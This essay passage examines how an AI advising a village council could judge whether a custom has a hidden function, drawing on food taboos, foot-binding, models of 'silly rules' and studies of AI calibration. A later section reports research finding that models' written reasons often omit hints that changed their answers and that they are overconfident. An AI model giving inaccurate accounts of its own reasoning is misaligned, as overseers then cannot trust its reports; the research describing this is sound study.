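The same process seems to have produced some useless taboos. Freshwater eels aren't toxic, but villagers see them as similar to morays, and the researchers suspect that some women extended the moray taboo to them. Women who avoided freshwater eel agreed less with the village consensus on the other foods (87% against 93%), which suggests they had learned the rules less well. Octopus may have attracted suspicion because it is hard to classify. Of 140 adults asked, 44% called octopus and squid a kind of fish and 39% put them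 with other animals. An AI that refuted the octopus taboo would probably be right, but it would make a serious mistake if it then dismissed the moray taboo for the same reason.

### Foot-binding in China

For about a thousand years, Chinese mothers bent their daughters' toes under the foot when the girls were about six to eight, and wrapped the foot tightly to keep it small. The pain lasted for years. By one estimate, perhaps a tenth of the girls died. Some Chinese writers condemned the practice throughout the nineteenth century, but parents who thought it useless kept doing it.

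Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains footbinding as a convention that no family could abandon on its own. He thinks it began at the imperial court as a way of controlling women and spread downwards as families competed to marry their daughters into higher ranks. Eventually people saw bound feet as a requirement for any decent marriage. A family that refused would spare its daughter the pain, but everyone believed she would then find no husband. Mackie compares this to an audience in which the front row stands up. Everyone behind has to stand too, and anyone who sits down alone sees nothing, although they would all be more comfortable sitting.

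His account also explains how such a custom can end quickly. Suppose 100 families marry among themselves. A family that stops binding alone runs a serious risk that its daughters won't find husbands. But if 20 families stop together and promise that their sons will marry girls with natural feet, their daughters will have men to marry. Each family that joins makes the group safer for the rest. Once enough have joined, perhaps 40, natural feet become the better choice even for families that made no promise. Persuading people that binding is bad lowers both numbers, because they will then accept a smaller choice of husbands for their daughters to avoid it.

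Missionaries founded the first society of this kind in 1874 and asked members to make both promises. A Chinese society founded in 1897 grew to 300,000 members. The Manchu rulers had tried to abolish foot-binding in 1665, with frightening penalties, and failed completely. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, 99% of girls had bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919.

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates explain foot-binding in the villages differently. CNN (2017) reports that they interviewed nearly 1,800 elderly women and concluded that the custom lasted because it made young girls sit still and do handwork for hours. It died out when factory cloth made that work worthless. One woman's memory in their book, *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, fits both explanations. Her mother told her that nobody would want her with such big feet, made her walk home in the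 bindings, and then sat her down to spin thread.

Later surveys cast some doubt on the marriage account. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) covers 7,314 rural women. In most regions, women with bound feet were no more likely than others to marry into a wealthier household. Ninety-nine per cent of the women married, although only 66% of those who had married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. This shows that bound feet were not necessary for marriage by then, but it is weaker evidence about 1850, when far fewer girls would have had natural feet.

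The evidence for handwork isn't overwhelming either. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, found that binding was correlated with handicraft production, especially for sale, but not with whether girls knew of the government's bans. But girls who made goods for sale were only 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet, and girls with bound feet didn't spin more yarn per day than the others. Mackie thinks the two accounts are compatible, with families weighing a better marriage match against the labour they would lose. Gates replies that hardly any of the women she interviewed had heard the societies' message.

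The pledges probably sped up the change in the cities, where the societies were active. Cheap cloth better explains the change in much of the countryside. Mackie proposed using pledges against female genital cutting in Africa too, but the University of Zurich describes a study in Sudan that casts doubt on this. Families in the same community differed widely in whether they cut their daughters, and many had private reasons for doing so. A public pledge could therefore attract only the families who were already willing to stop.

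If Bossen and Gates are right, foot-binding had a function because it brought in money for the household, but it also maimed the girls' feet. A reformer in 1890 who called the practice pointless would have been mistaken, though still right to want it abolished.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Three of these customs probably did some good and one did terrible harm, but that doesn't mean three in four customs are useful. People know about the water temples because an anthropologist found out what they did. If he had found nothing, few people outside Bali would have heard of them.

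Suppose there are 1,000 unexplained customs, researchers find the function of one functional custom in five, and somebody writes a book about the ten most striking discoveries. If only 50 of the customs are functional, researchers will find ten functions, and the book will include them all. If 600 are functional, they will find 120, and the book will still contain ten. Readers can't tell from the book whether 50 or 600 of the customs are functional.

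In *Sick Societies* (1992), Robert Edgerton, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that his colleagues had too readily assumed that any long-lasting practice must be good for the people who kept it, and had then looked until they found a benefit. He collected counterexamples. The Marind-anim of New Guinea, for example, had brides take part in ritual sex with many men to make the brides fertile, but the practice probably made many of these women infertile through infection. Edgerton also discusses the Tasmanians, who stopped eating fish thousands of years ago, although some archaeologists think this made sense because seals and shellfish were better food.

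Edgerton is right that a clever observer can invent a benefit for almost anything. His examples refute the claim that old customs are always useful, and any adviser who relies on tradition should know them. But he chose his cases, so his book can't show how common harmful customs are.

A better method is to test every practice in a set, including the dull ones. Researchers have done this mostly with food and medicine. Henrich and Henrich's list of 17 foods is a small example. Ten of the foods were each avoided in pregnancy by at least an eighth of the women, and five of those ten were the toxic sea creatures. The other five were mostly harmless, though some women said that spices upset nursing babies, and porcupine fish is dangerous if the cook makes a mistake. In this list, nearly universal agreement among the women was a very good sign that a taboo was useful rather than doubtful.

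In *Empirical Aztec Medicine*, Ortiz de Montellano (1975) compared Aztec claims about 25 medicinal plants with what chemists knew of them. He judged that 16 would produce most of the effects the Aztecs claimed, four might, and five probably would not. That is a high success rate, but he was judging by Aztec standards. Aztec healers blamed some headaches on too much blood in the head, so a plant that caused a nosebleed counted as working, whether or not it made the patient better.

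Saslis-Lagoudakis and colleagues (2012), in *Phylogenies reveal predictive power of traditional medicine in bioprospecting*, studied a much larger set of about 1,500 medicinal plants among the 20,000 species that grow in Nepal, New Zealand and the Cape of South Africa. People in these three distant places had picked closely related plants for similar illnesses, and the plant groups they favoured contained more species with known medical effects than random samples did. The three populations are unlikely to have copied one another, so the most natural explanation is that each had noticed real effects. These results show that traditional choices beat chance, but not that most of the remedies work.

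Testing a whole set of cases can also overturn a popular explanation. Henrich and Henrich mention spices as another useful custom, citing research that cooks in hot countries use more of them because spices kill germs in meat. Bromham and colleagues (2021), in *There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries is an adaptation to reducing infection risk*, checked 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines. Temperature no longer explained how much spice people used once the researchers accounted for similarities between neighbouring cuisines and for the many other differences between hot and cold countries, including wealth. The best-known argument that spices are useful has therefore failed, though they may still do some good.

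These studies support moderate trust in traditional food and medicine, where people often find out within days whether something has made them ill. They give no figure for ceremonies, mourning periods or sowing dates.

### Signs that a particular custom is functional

Without a general rate, the council has to look at features of its own custom. The cases differ in ways that help.

| Custom | Who bears the burden | Who gains | How soon a mistake shows |
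|---|---|---|---|
| Balinese planting calendar | Farmers, especially those short of water | Farmers, and perhaps their rulers | At the next harvest |
| Leaving manioc to stand | Women who make the bread | Everyone who eats it | In days for taste, in years for illness |
| Fijian food taboos | Pregnant and nursing women | The same women and their babies | Soon after eating a toxic fish |
| Foot-binding | Young girls | Parents seeking income or a good match | At once for pain, about ten years later for marriage |

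The burden a custom imposes is a good sign only if the people who bear it could abandon the custom. Fijian women give up moray eel and turtle, which the villagers prize, and they do so partly for their own sake. Foot-binding was far more burdensome, but a six-year-old had no say in it. Its burden shows that somebody wanted the custom badly, and the council would have to ask who that was.

People are more likely to have corrected their mistakes when feedback is quick. A subak that plants at the wrong time sees its neighbours' better harvest within the year. Slow feedback makes both harms and benefits harder to detect. The Fore of Papua New Guinea used to eat their dead relatives at funerals, which spread kuru, a fatal brain disease that can take decades to appear. The Fore blamed sorcerers for the deaths because they could not trace the cause, just as the Tukanoans could not trace a case of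 goitre to badly prepared bread. When effects are slow, an AI's failure to find a function is therefore weaker evidence that the council can safely abolish the custom, but the custom's age is also weaker evidence that it is safe to keep.

A change in circumstances can remove a custom's function or make it more important. If Bossen and Gates are right, factory cloth removed the reason for keeping girls at the spinning wheel. In Bali, the new rice and continuous cropping gave pests more to eat, which made a shared break between crops more valuable just as the government abolished it. So the council has to ask whether a change has made any function the custom might have more or less important.

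The village's ceremony does poorly on some of these signs, since families can't opt out and the elders who decide may not be the ones who lose most. But the Balinese case suggests a function that the AI overlooked, which is that the rule makes every family sow after the same night. If the fields lie side by side and share the same rats and insects, sowing together could by itself protect the crop, even if the elders choose the date at random.

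Making the ceremony voluntary would then be the wrong change, even though it looked like a safe compromise, because families would sow at different times and the pests would always have another field to move to. A better trial would let families with neighbouring fields sow a large block early together while the rest of the village waited, and compare the pest damage over several seasons. If a shared date turned out to be the useful part, the council could announce one and make the night on the ridge optional.

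## Can a rule with no effect of its own still matter?

Suppose the council runs its trial and finds that families who sowed early lost no more to pests than families who waited. Then the AI was right that the ceremony does nothing for the harvest. But it could still be wrong to say that the village can safely abolish the ceremony, because people may learn something useful from watching their neighbours keep a rule, even a rule that has no other effect.

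Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, built a mathematical model of this idea. They call a rule important if obeying it directly benefits somebody else, as a speed limit does, and silly if nobody gets a direct material benefit, as with a rule that people must cover their heads in public. A silly rule may still have an indirect function.

### The Awá and their arrows

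Their example comes from ethnographers' work on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm in smoke. Smoking may make the wooden shaft harder and straighter, but the ethnographers saw no practical reason to smoke the feathers or keep the arrows warm. The men also make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

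An AI that learned arrow-making by watching the Awá, and kept only the steps that help an arrow fly, would drop much of what they do and break Awá rules. One Awá man makes his arrows differently, about 2.3 metres long instead of the usual 1.4 to 1.7, with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and women use them to make ornaments for religious rituals.

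The mockery shows that the Awá care about these rules, but not that the rules do them any good, since punishment can keep almost any rule going. The ethnographers could also be wrong that the rules make no practical difference. Smoke might keep insects out of the feathers. So the Awá example illustrates what a silly rule might look like, but the argument that such rules are useful depends on the model.

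### A group that has to guess who will punish

In the model, members of a group meet in random pairs. One member of each pair is the possible victim of a rule-breaker and the other is a bystander. Some members, the punishers, always act against a violation they witness, and the rest never do. Punishers signal that they are ready to act, which slightly lowers their payoff each time. A potential rule-breaker from outside the group obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.

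If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when he breaks it. When a share θ of the members are punishers, the victim can therefore expect

θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1,

which is positive only if more than half of the members punish. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing, but still sees whether the bystander was a punisher.

Members do not know θ, so they estimate it from the bystanders they have seen. Before each interaction, they may leave the group and receive a payoff of zero from then on. Someone who leaves learns nothing new, so she never has a reason to come back. A group can therefore fall apart even though most of its members are punishers, if enough of them come to believe otherwise.

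Silly rules give members extra chances to check. To measure that benefit alone, the researchers had to stop silly interactions from crowding out important ones. Members value a payoff less the later it comes, by a factor γ for each interaction they have to wait. If nine interactions in ten are silly, the important ones come ten times further apart, and members would discount them heavily just for that reason. The researchers therefore replace γ with

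γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ),

where d is the share of interactions that are silly. If γ is 0.99 and d is 0.9, the new factor is 0.999. An endless series of important interactions worth 1 each then has a total value of 100, with or without silly ones in between. In effect, the group with silly rules fits ten interactions into the time the other group takes for one.

This assumption suits a greeting better than it suits the village's ceremony, because greeting a neighbour takes almost no time, while waiting for the ceremony may take weeks out of the growing season.

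### Fifty observations instead of five

Suppose something such as a feud has shaken the members' confidence in one another. The model represents a member's beliefs with two numbers, which work like counts of the punishers and non-punishers she has already seen. A shaken member starts with 1.2 and 0.8, so she expects 60% of bystanders to punish but is very unsure. If the first bystander she meets is not a punisher, her estimate falls to 1.2/3, or 40%, which is below the 50% at which membership becomes worthwhile. A member with long experience, whose counts are 30 and 20, would lower her estimate only from 60% to 59%.

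Now suppose that 60% of the members really are punishers, and that the shaken member sees exactly that share. After *n* observations, the standard deviation of her belief, a measure of how unsure she is, equals

√(0.24 / (*n* + 3)).

After 5 observations this is about 0.17, and she still sees roughly a 30% chance that fewer than half of the members punish. After 50 observations it is about 0.07, much the same as for the experienced member, and the chance falls to about 7%. In a group with only important rules, she would have to risk being a victim in 50 important interactions to learn this much. If nine interactions in ten are silly, only about five of the 50 are important.

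The simulations support this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting and measured time by the number of important interactions. In one test, they gave members the shaken belief, made 60% of them punishers and kept the burden of signalling low. When nine in ten interactions were silly, about 75% of the groups still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising, even when they survived.

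In another test, only 40% of the members were punishers, so members could expect to lose by staying in the group. Most groups with many silly rules broke up within a few time steps, while groups with fewer took much longer. The researchers count this as a benefit because members got out of a bad group sooner. But in the model, members lose nothing by leaving. A villager who leaves gives up her fields and most of the people she knows, so finding out early that too few people enforce the rules is worth less to her.

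Silly rules did harm when members were already confident and each signal greatly reduced the punisher's payoff. When 60% of members are punishers, an important interaction is worth 0.2 on average to the victim. If nine interactions in ten are silly, a punisher signals ten times for every important interaction. When each signal reduces the payoff by 0.02, ten signals cancel the whole 0.2, and groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly under these conditions. When each signal reduces it by 0.0005, the total loss is only 0.005, which hardly matters.

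The village looks more like the case in which silly rules did harm. Its ceremony is expensive, and if the same families have lived there for generations, they probably already know who would stand up for whom.

### Practice in enforcing rules

A silly rule might also help people get better at enforcement. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, first released in 2020 and published in a journal in 2022) tested this with software agents.

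Each agent is a small neural network that starts by acting at random and learns from rewards. Eight agents at a time move around a simple two-dimensional world and eat berries worth 4 points each. One kind of berry is poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent eats one, the berries it eats are worth only 1 point each. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to work out which one caused the drop. In groups without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous kind.

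Other groups had a taboo on the poisonous berry. An agent that ate one changed colour, and only the other agents could see the change. Any agent could fire a beam that took 35 points from its target. The shooter lost 20 points for firing at an innocent agent and gained 15 for firing at a taboo-breaker. Eating the berry now brought a quick penalty as well as a slow one, and the agents learned to leave it alone.

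In a third set of groups, the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry. For a period in the middle of training, these groups earned more in total than groups with only the useful taboo, even though agents gave up good food and every successful punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points. With two forbidden berries, agents broke taboos more often at first, which gave the others more practice in catching offenders, a skill they could use to enforce any taboo. As punishment became quicker and more reliable, agents learned sooner to avoid the poisonous berry.

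The researchers also put single agents in a room with only one object. Agents from groups with two taboos were quicker to punish a taboo-breaker and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry, which supports this explanation.

The gain was temporary. The researchers compared 15 groups of each kind over ten periods of training, and after correcting for the ten comparisons, they found a clear difference in only two periods. If the same is true of people, a silly rule would mainly help children, newcomers and others who are still learning how a community deals with offenders.

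Köster and colleagues also chose which berries were taboo and supplied the reward for punishing, and they accept that their result does not show why human societies have silly rules. They mention that people may instead keep all their inherited rules because they cannot tell which ones matter. If so, a village that could reliably identify a silly rule could drop it at no loss.

### Do people learn about one rule from another?

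Both studies assume that enforcement carries over between rules. In the first model, the same members punish violations of silly and important rules, but this may not hold in a real village. If 60% of villagers would punish a family for sowing early but only 40% would punish a family for stealing irrigation water, a newcomer who watched fifty cases of early sowing would confidently overestimate how many would punish theft.

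There is some evidence that people do generalise. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (Désilets, Brisson and colleagues, 2026), 314 adults in Quebec read 17 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as swearing at a daycare centre. For each one, they said whether they would do nothing, gossip, avoid the person or make a derogatory remark. They then saw how other people had responded to 22 other violations, with one type of punishment dominating. When they went through the original 17 again, they chose that punishment more often. But the situations were hypothetical, 293 of the participants were women, and the study measured what people would do themselves rather than what they expected of others.

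*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, which show how readily people follow a pointless rule. There were 14,034 participants, mostly online. In the main task, each participant moved a circle across a screen past a red traffic light. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green, but made clear that going straight through would earn the most. Between 55% and 70% waited, even though it cost them about half their money and nobody else gained or lost by what they did.

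Rule-breaking spread when participants could see it. In a later round, some watched the moves of up to six earlier players. Compliance was 77% among people who saw nobody, and about eight percentage points lower among those who saw a group of two or more with a single rule-breaker. When all six broke the rule, 55% still followed it. In a separate test, seeing violations made people judge rule-breaking less inappropriate. Gächter and colleagues also note that people who follow such rules are more likely to cooperate in other tasks when their partners do. This roughly fits what defenders of silly rules would hope, since it suggests that a neighbour who keeps a pointless custom may be a slightly better person to lend seed to.

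But these experiments also weaken the first model, in which people obey only when a bystander would punish them. In a follow-up, 55% of participants waited even with no threat. That figure rose only to 78% when breaking the rule carried a 90% chance of losing all their money and would also cancel a donation to charity.

Habit may explain much of what people do in real villages too. ASU News' *New research* (2025) describes fieldwork by a researcher named Yan on how people who farm together divide the harvest. Most thought shares should depend on how much each person had worked, and they correctly guessed that their neighbours agreed, but they still divided the crop equally by household. One participant said, "we do what we have always been doing". If villagers wait for the ceremony out of habit, a newcomer who sees them all waiting learns little about who would help her if someone stole her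 water. She would learn more in a year when somebody sowed early.

Punishing people for harmless acts can also backfire. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) describes an experiment in which 358 people read about imaginary societies. In each, an authority caught someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and decided whether to punish it. Participants who already believed the act was not wrong thought an authority who punished it cared less about justice, and was more biased against the offender, than one who let it go.

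This need not trouble a village where everyone believes that sowing early is wrong, but the AI's reply could weaken that shared belief. If it persuades half the village that the ceremony is pointless, an elder who scolds an early sower may look fair to one half and spiteful to the other. The AI would have been right about the harvest, but its answer could still destroy an indirect function of the ceremony.

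### AI agents as newcomers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if large numbers of artificial agents joined a human group and ignored its silly rules, as driverless cars might on a motorway. People might then learn less from each encounter about whether others will enforce the rules that matter. The researchers leave the question open.

More recent work suggests that current AI systems would often miss such rules even if they were trying to follow them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into simulated cafés, libraries and other public places, where every agent is subject to a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule. For example, one rule allows agents to move only on even-numbered turns, and another makes the queue zigzag. Any agent that breaks the rule gets a red X visible to everyone. The model has 200 steps to work out the rule, then must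 complete new tasks without breaking it.

The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, passed 55.3% of tests in the place where it had learned the rule, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so it had more trouble discovering rules than following them. People reached 88% when only the best human result for each rule was counted, although an average person would presumably do worse.

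The models learned mostly from their own penalties, less from the penalties of others, and almost nothing from watching others obey. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 moves that broke the supposed rule without penalty, and changed its mind only after it was penalised itself. People in the same test said they relied mainly on watching others, or on a combination of that and their own mistakes. Agents that learn like these models would pick up little of the information that silly rules are supposed to provide. They would also break many of the rules, and people who saw this might become less careful about following them.

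### Some cheap rules, but not any particular one

Even if silly rules help human communities as they do in the models, that gives the council little reason to keep this ceremony. In both models, the benefit comes from having more rules to watch and enforce, whichever rules they are. A village with customary greetings, a seating order at feasts and special clothes for funerals already has plenty. Suppose a newcomer sees 50 useful examples of enforcement a year, three of which involve the ceremony. By the formula above, abolishing it would raise the standard deviation of her belief from 0.067 to 0.069, which she would never notice. Dropping many such rules together could have a much larger effect.

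The models also assume that the important rules are worth enforcing, because in both, breaking one harms somebody by definition. But neighbours who are good at stopping water theft may be just as good at stopping a widow from remarrying. If a silly rule strengthens enforcement, it does so for harmful rules as well as useful ones, and a council that wanted to protect the widow might even welcome slightly weaker enforcement.

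If the village did need more shared rules, perhaps because many strangers had recently moved in, it could probably make new ones. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) found in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously* that even young children enforce rules they invented themselves. However, a new rule starts without the meaning that the Awá attach to their feathers, and villagers may not take it seriously for years. The council could avoid this problem by keeping the part of the old custom that places little burden on families. It could still expect every family to spend the night on the ridge, where everyone can see who comes and what happens to those who stay away, but let them sow whenever they like.

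## What can an AI know about a custom, and what does its confidence show?

The council's AI can rely only on text. Outsiders wrote much of what it has read about ceremonies, and they wrote about some places far more than others.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that a language model is less like an intelligent agent than like a library or a market, which gives people access to what others have already worked out. Even someone who thinks they underrate the models can accept their point that training makes a model accurate on average, so it tends to do best in situations that are common in its training text and worst in rare ones. A ceremony that only one village holds, on one ridge, is a very rare situation. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi add that a model may give no sign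 that a situation is unfamiliar to it.

### How a function gets into the written record

An AI can learn a custom's function from text only if somebody noticed the effect, somebody wrote it down, the text survived, and the model connects it with the right custom.

The Fijian food taboos show how much can be missing from the written record of a custom. In the early 1930s, the ethnographer Thompson worked at the opposite end of the Fijian islands from Yasawa. She recorded pregnancy taboos under the same Fijian name that Yasawa women use today, and mentioned sea turtles and moray eels. In the 1980s, medical researchers reported that ciguatera toxins can harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. A reader of both her work and theirs could have guessed what the taboos were for. But that reader could not have learned from any archive how much poisoning the taboos prevent, because nobody knew until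 Henrich and Henrich interviewed the women.

In the interviews, the researchers asked the women to name forbidden foods themselves before showing them the checklist of 17 foods. Most named red snapper, which is highly toxic and was not on the checklist, so an AI that worked from the checklist would have missed this taboo.

People also leave out what they cannot put into words or think too obvious to mention. A visitor writing about the village ceremony might describe every song but not where the elders look while they sing.

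Even when an ethnographer did write something down, models may misread it. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The models had to say which of 121 features each ritual had, such as dancing, and how long it lasted. They were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the features that are present without adding others. On the main set of 115 features, the models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41.

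The models did better on what the texts stated outright. The best models scored above 0.60 on whether a ritual was a funeral or an initiation, but below 0.30 on features that a reader has to infer, such as how much discomfort the participants felt. A custom's unrecognised function is usually something a reader has to infer. The scores may be a little harsh, since a single expert's reading served as the right answer for almost all of the main set, and people disagree about such texts too. But the models disagreed with one another much more than two human coders did.

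A second test shows that models' knowledge of recorded customs is patchy. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote about history, beliefs, customs, language and cultural symbols in eleven language groups. Each question had one short answer with a published source. Of the 21 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 67.9% fully correct, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second with 55.1%. Almost half of all the wrong answers misidentified a practice, belief or symbol.

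Searching the web helped less than one might expect, raising two models' scores by four or five percentage points and a third's not at all. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so a search in English would usually find none.

These scores are low partly by design, because the question writers tested their draft questions on commercial models and reviewed the easy questions. Newer models would probably score higher. But every answer in the set was already in print somewhere, so the test leaves out customs that nobody has described, where a model should do worse.

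### When silence is evidence

If an AI finds no function for a custom, the council needs to know how likely it was to find one that existed. The steps above give a rough way to estimate the miss rate:

*m* = 1 − (noticed × written down × available to the model × recognised),

where each term is the chance of that step, given that the earlier ones happened.

Suppose that several researchers have studied a custom, and that the four chances are 90%, 95%, 95% and 90%. The AI would then miss about 27% of real functions. If the council started with a 30% chance that the custom had a function, that chance would fall to about 10% if the AI reported none. For the village ceremony, 30%, 20%, 50% and 80% might be fairer guesses. The AI would then miss about 98% of real functions, and the chance of a function would stay at almost 30%. A better model raises the fourth chance and perhaps the third, but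 not the first two.

There is a Fijian taboo on freshwater eels, but the lack of reported poisonings is strong evidence that these eels don't carry the same danger as morays. Researchers have studied fish toxins for decades, a poisonous eel makes people ill quickly, and doctors write up such illnesses, so somebody would probably have reported the danger if it existed.

A lack of reported effects is much weaker evidence that a custom has none when the effect would be slow to appear, like the nerve damage from badly prepared cassava. It is also weaker evidence when the effect depends on a whole system, like the pest control in Bali, which no farmer could achieve or test in his own field. And if everyone follows a custom, as with the main Fijian taboos, there is nobody to compare them with.

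Sometimes no written source explains a custom because the science needed to explain it does not exist yet. Native American cooks added lye, ash or lime to their maize, which released niacin, a vitamin that the body could not otherwise get from it. People who live mainly on untreated maize can develop pellagra, a disease of niacin deficiency. An AI can explain this today, but it could not have done so using only texts written before chemists understood vitamins, because none of them mentioned niacin.

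### Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

The council might hope the AI would at least sound unsure when it knows little. Researchers test this by asking models how likely their answers are to be right. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the questions where it states 80% confidence.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap was worst on hard questions. In one set, the models estimated an American's age at death from the person's sex and current age. They stated a 34.2% chance of being within a year of the truth, when the real chance was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, they stated 80.5%, when the real chance was 92.0%. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but much less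 than their accuracy did.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. On the lifespan questions, the correlation between their stated confidence and their real chance of being right was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also give grounds for optimism. They put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to fifteen models and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated chance and what happened. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly states 25% can expect

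0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. With only one volunteer, the comparison with people is rough. Five of the fifteen models did worse than honest guessing, but the best models plainly can express doubt. Fifty of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of one kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the better models mostly stated about 25% confidence, as they should.

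Models did much worse on cultural questions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they gave answers with more than 90% confidence. Part of this is due to how the researchers picked their questions, since almost any confidence will look excessive on a set chosen to expose models' mistakes. Models may also have trouble recognizing which cultural questions they can't answer. The kiosk question is obviously unanswerable, but a question about a mourning custom looks just like thousands of others whose answers are in books, so a model can't tell from the question that this answer is missing.

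Models also differ in how often they give a definite answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to 38.8% of the cultural questions and a wrong one to 21.7%. GPT-5.5 almost always gave an answer, and 43.2% of its answers were wrong. A council that wants to know when the AI is guessing might prefer Claude Opus 4.7, even though it got fewer questions right.

A model's confidence in an answer can depend on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model. The council could therefore paste the AI's verdict into a new conversation, present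 it as a neighbour's opinion, and ask how likely it is to be right.

There may eventually be a better remedy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a signal inside models that tracks fairly well whether an answer is correct but is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Using the signal to adjust the stated confidence made it more accurate. The council would have to rely on the developer for this, because it cannot look inside a commercial model.

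All these tests used questions with known answers. Nobody has a list of unexplained customs and their true functions, so if the AI tells the council it is 90% sure the ceremony is pointless, no study shows how often such a statement is right.

### Do the reasons explain the answer?

The AI also gave the council reasons. Researchers test whether a model's reasons reflect what produced its answer by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

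*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. A hint that changed the answer was presumably part of the cause, so honest reasoning should mention it. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The worst model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, and the best in 89.9%. Earlier tests by Chen and other researchers found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

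Hints that appealed to the user's opinion went unmentioned almost half the time. So if the council wrote that some villagers think the ceremony is a superstition, that remark may have swayed the verdict without appearing in the AI's reasons.

The council probably sees even less than these figures suggest, because many systems hide the reasoning and show only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a keyword count found mentions of the hint in 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Counting keywords is crude, and Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but the method alone can't explain a gap of 59 points.

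Asking the AI to explain its mistakes may not help much either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify which text a teenager had written, then explained their errors after learning the answer. One model was especially self-critical and used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, yet the stereotype affected its judgments more than any other model's.

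People do much the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued that people often cannot observe the processes behind their own judgments and explain them with general beliefs about how such judgments work. In later experiments, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Many people did not notice and gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down.

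The elders may be inventing their reasons too. The same could be true of some reasons reported in *Restricting diet for perceived health benefit*, where a few Cambodian women said they avoided certain foods to make their babies more beautiful. It would be unfair to dismiss the AI for inventing reasons while trusting the elders.

Models can also learn to describe themselves better. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested this with choices between options that differed in five respects. The researchers worked out how much each respect influenced a model's choices and compared this with the model's own reports. After training, these reports were about as accurate as people's reports in similar studies. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their internal workings. But a model that can report accurately will not necessarily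 do so when a village council asks about a ceremony.

A conclusion can be true even if the reason given for it is invented. The elders may choose good sowing dates and explain them badly, and the AI may be right about the ceremony for reasons that appear nowhere in its answer. The stated reasons are still useful as claims to check. If the AI says that the ceremony comes from an older religion, the council can ask which religion, and where else people practised it, whether or not this idea influenced the verdict.

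### Finding functions that people have lost

An AI may be more useful for suggesting what a custom does than for concluding that it does nothing. It can read parish registers, colonial reports and old farming manuals in languages nobody on the council knows, which few reformers would have time to do. Farrell and colleagues suggest that models could find patterns across human knowledge that no single person could see.

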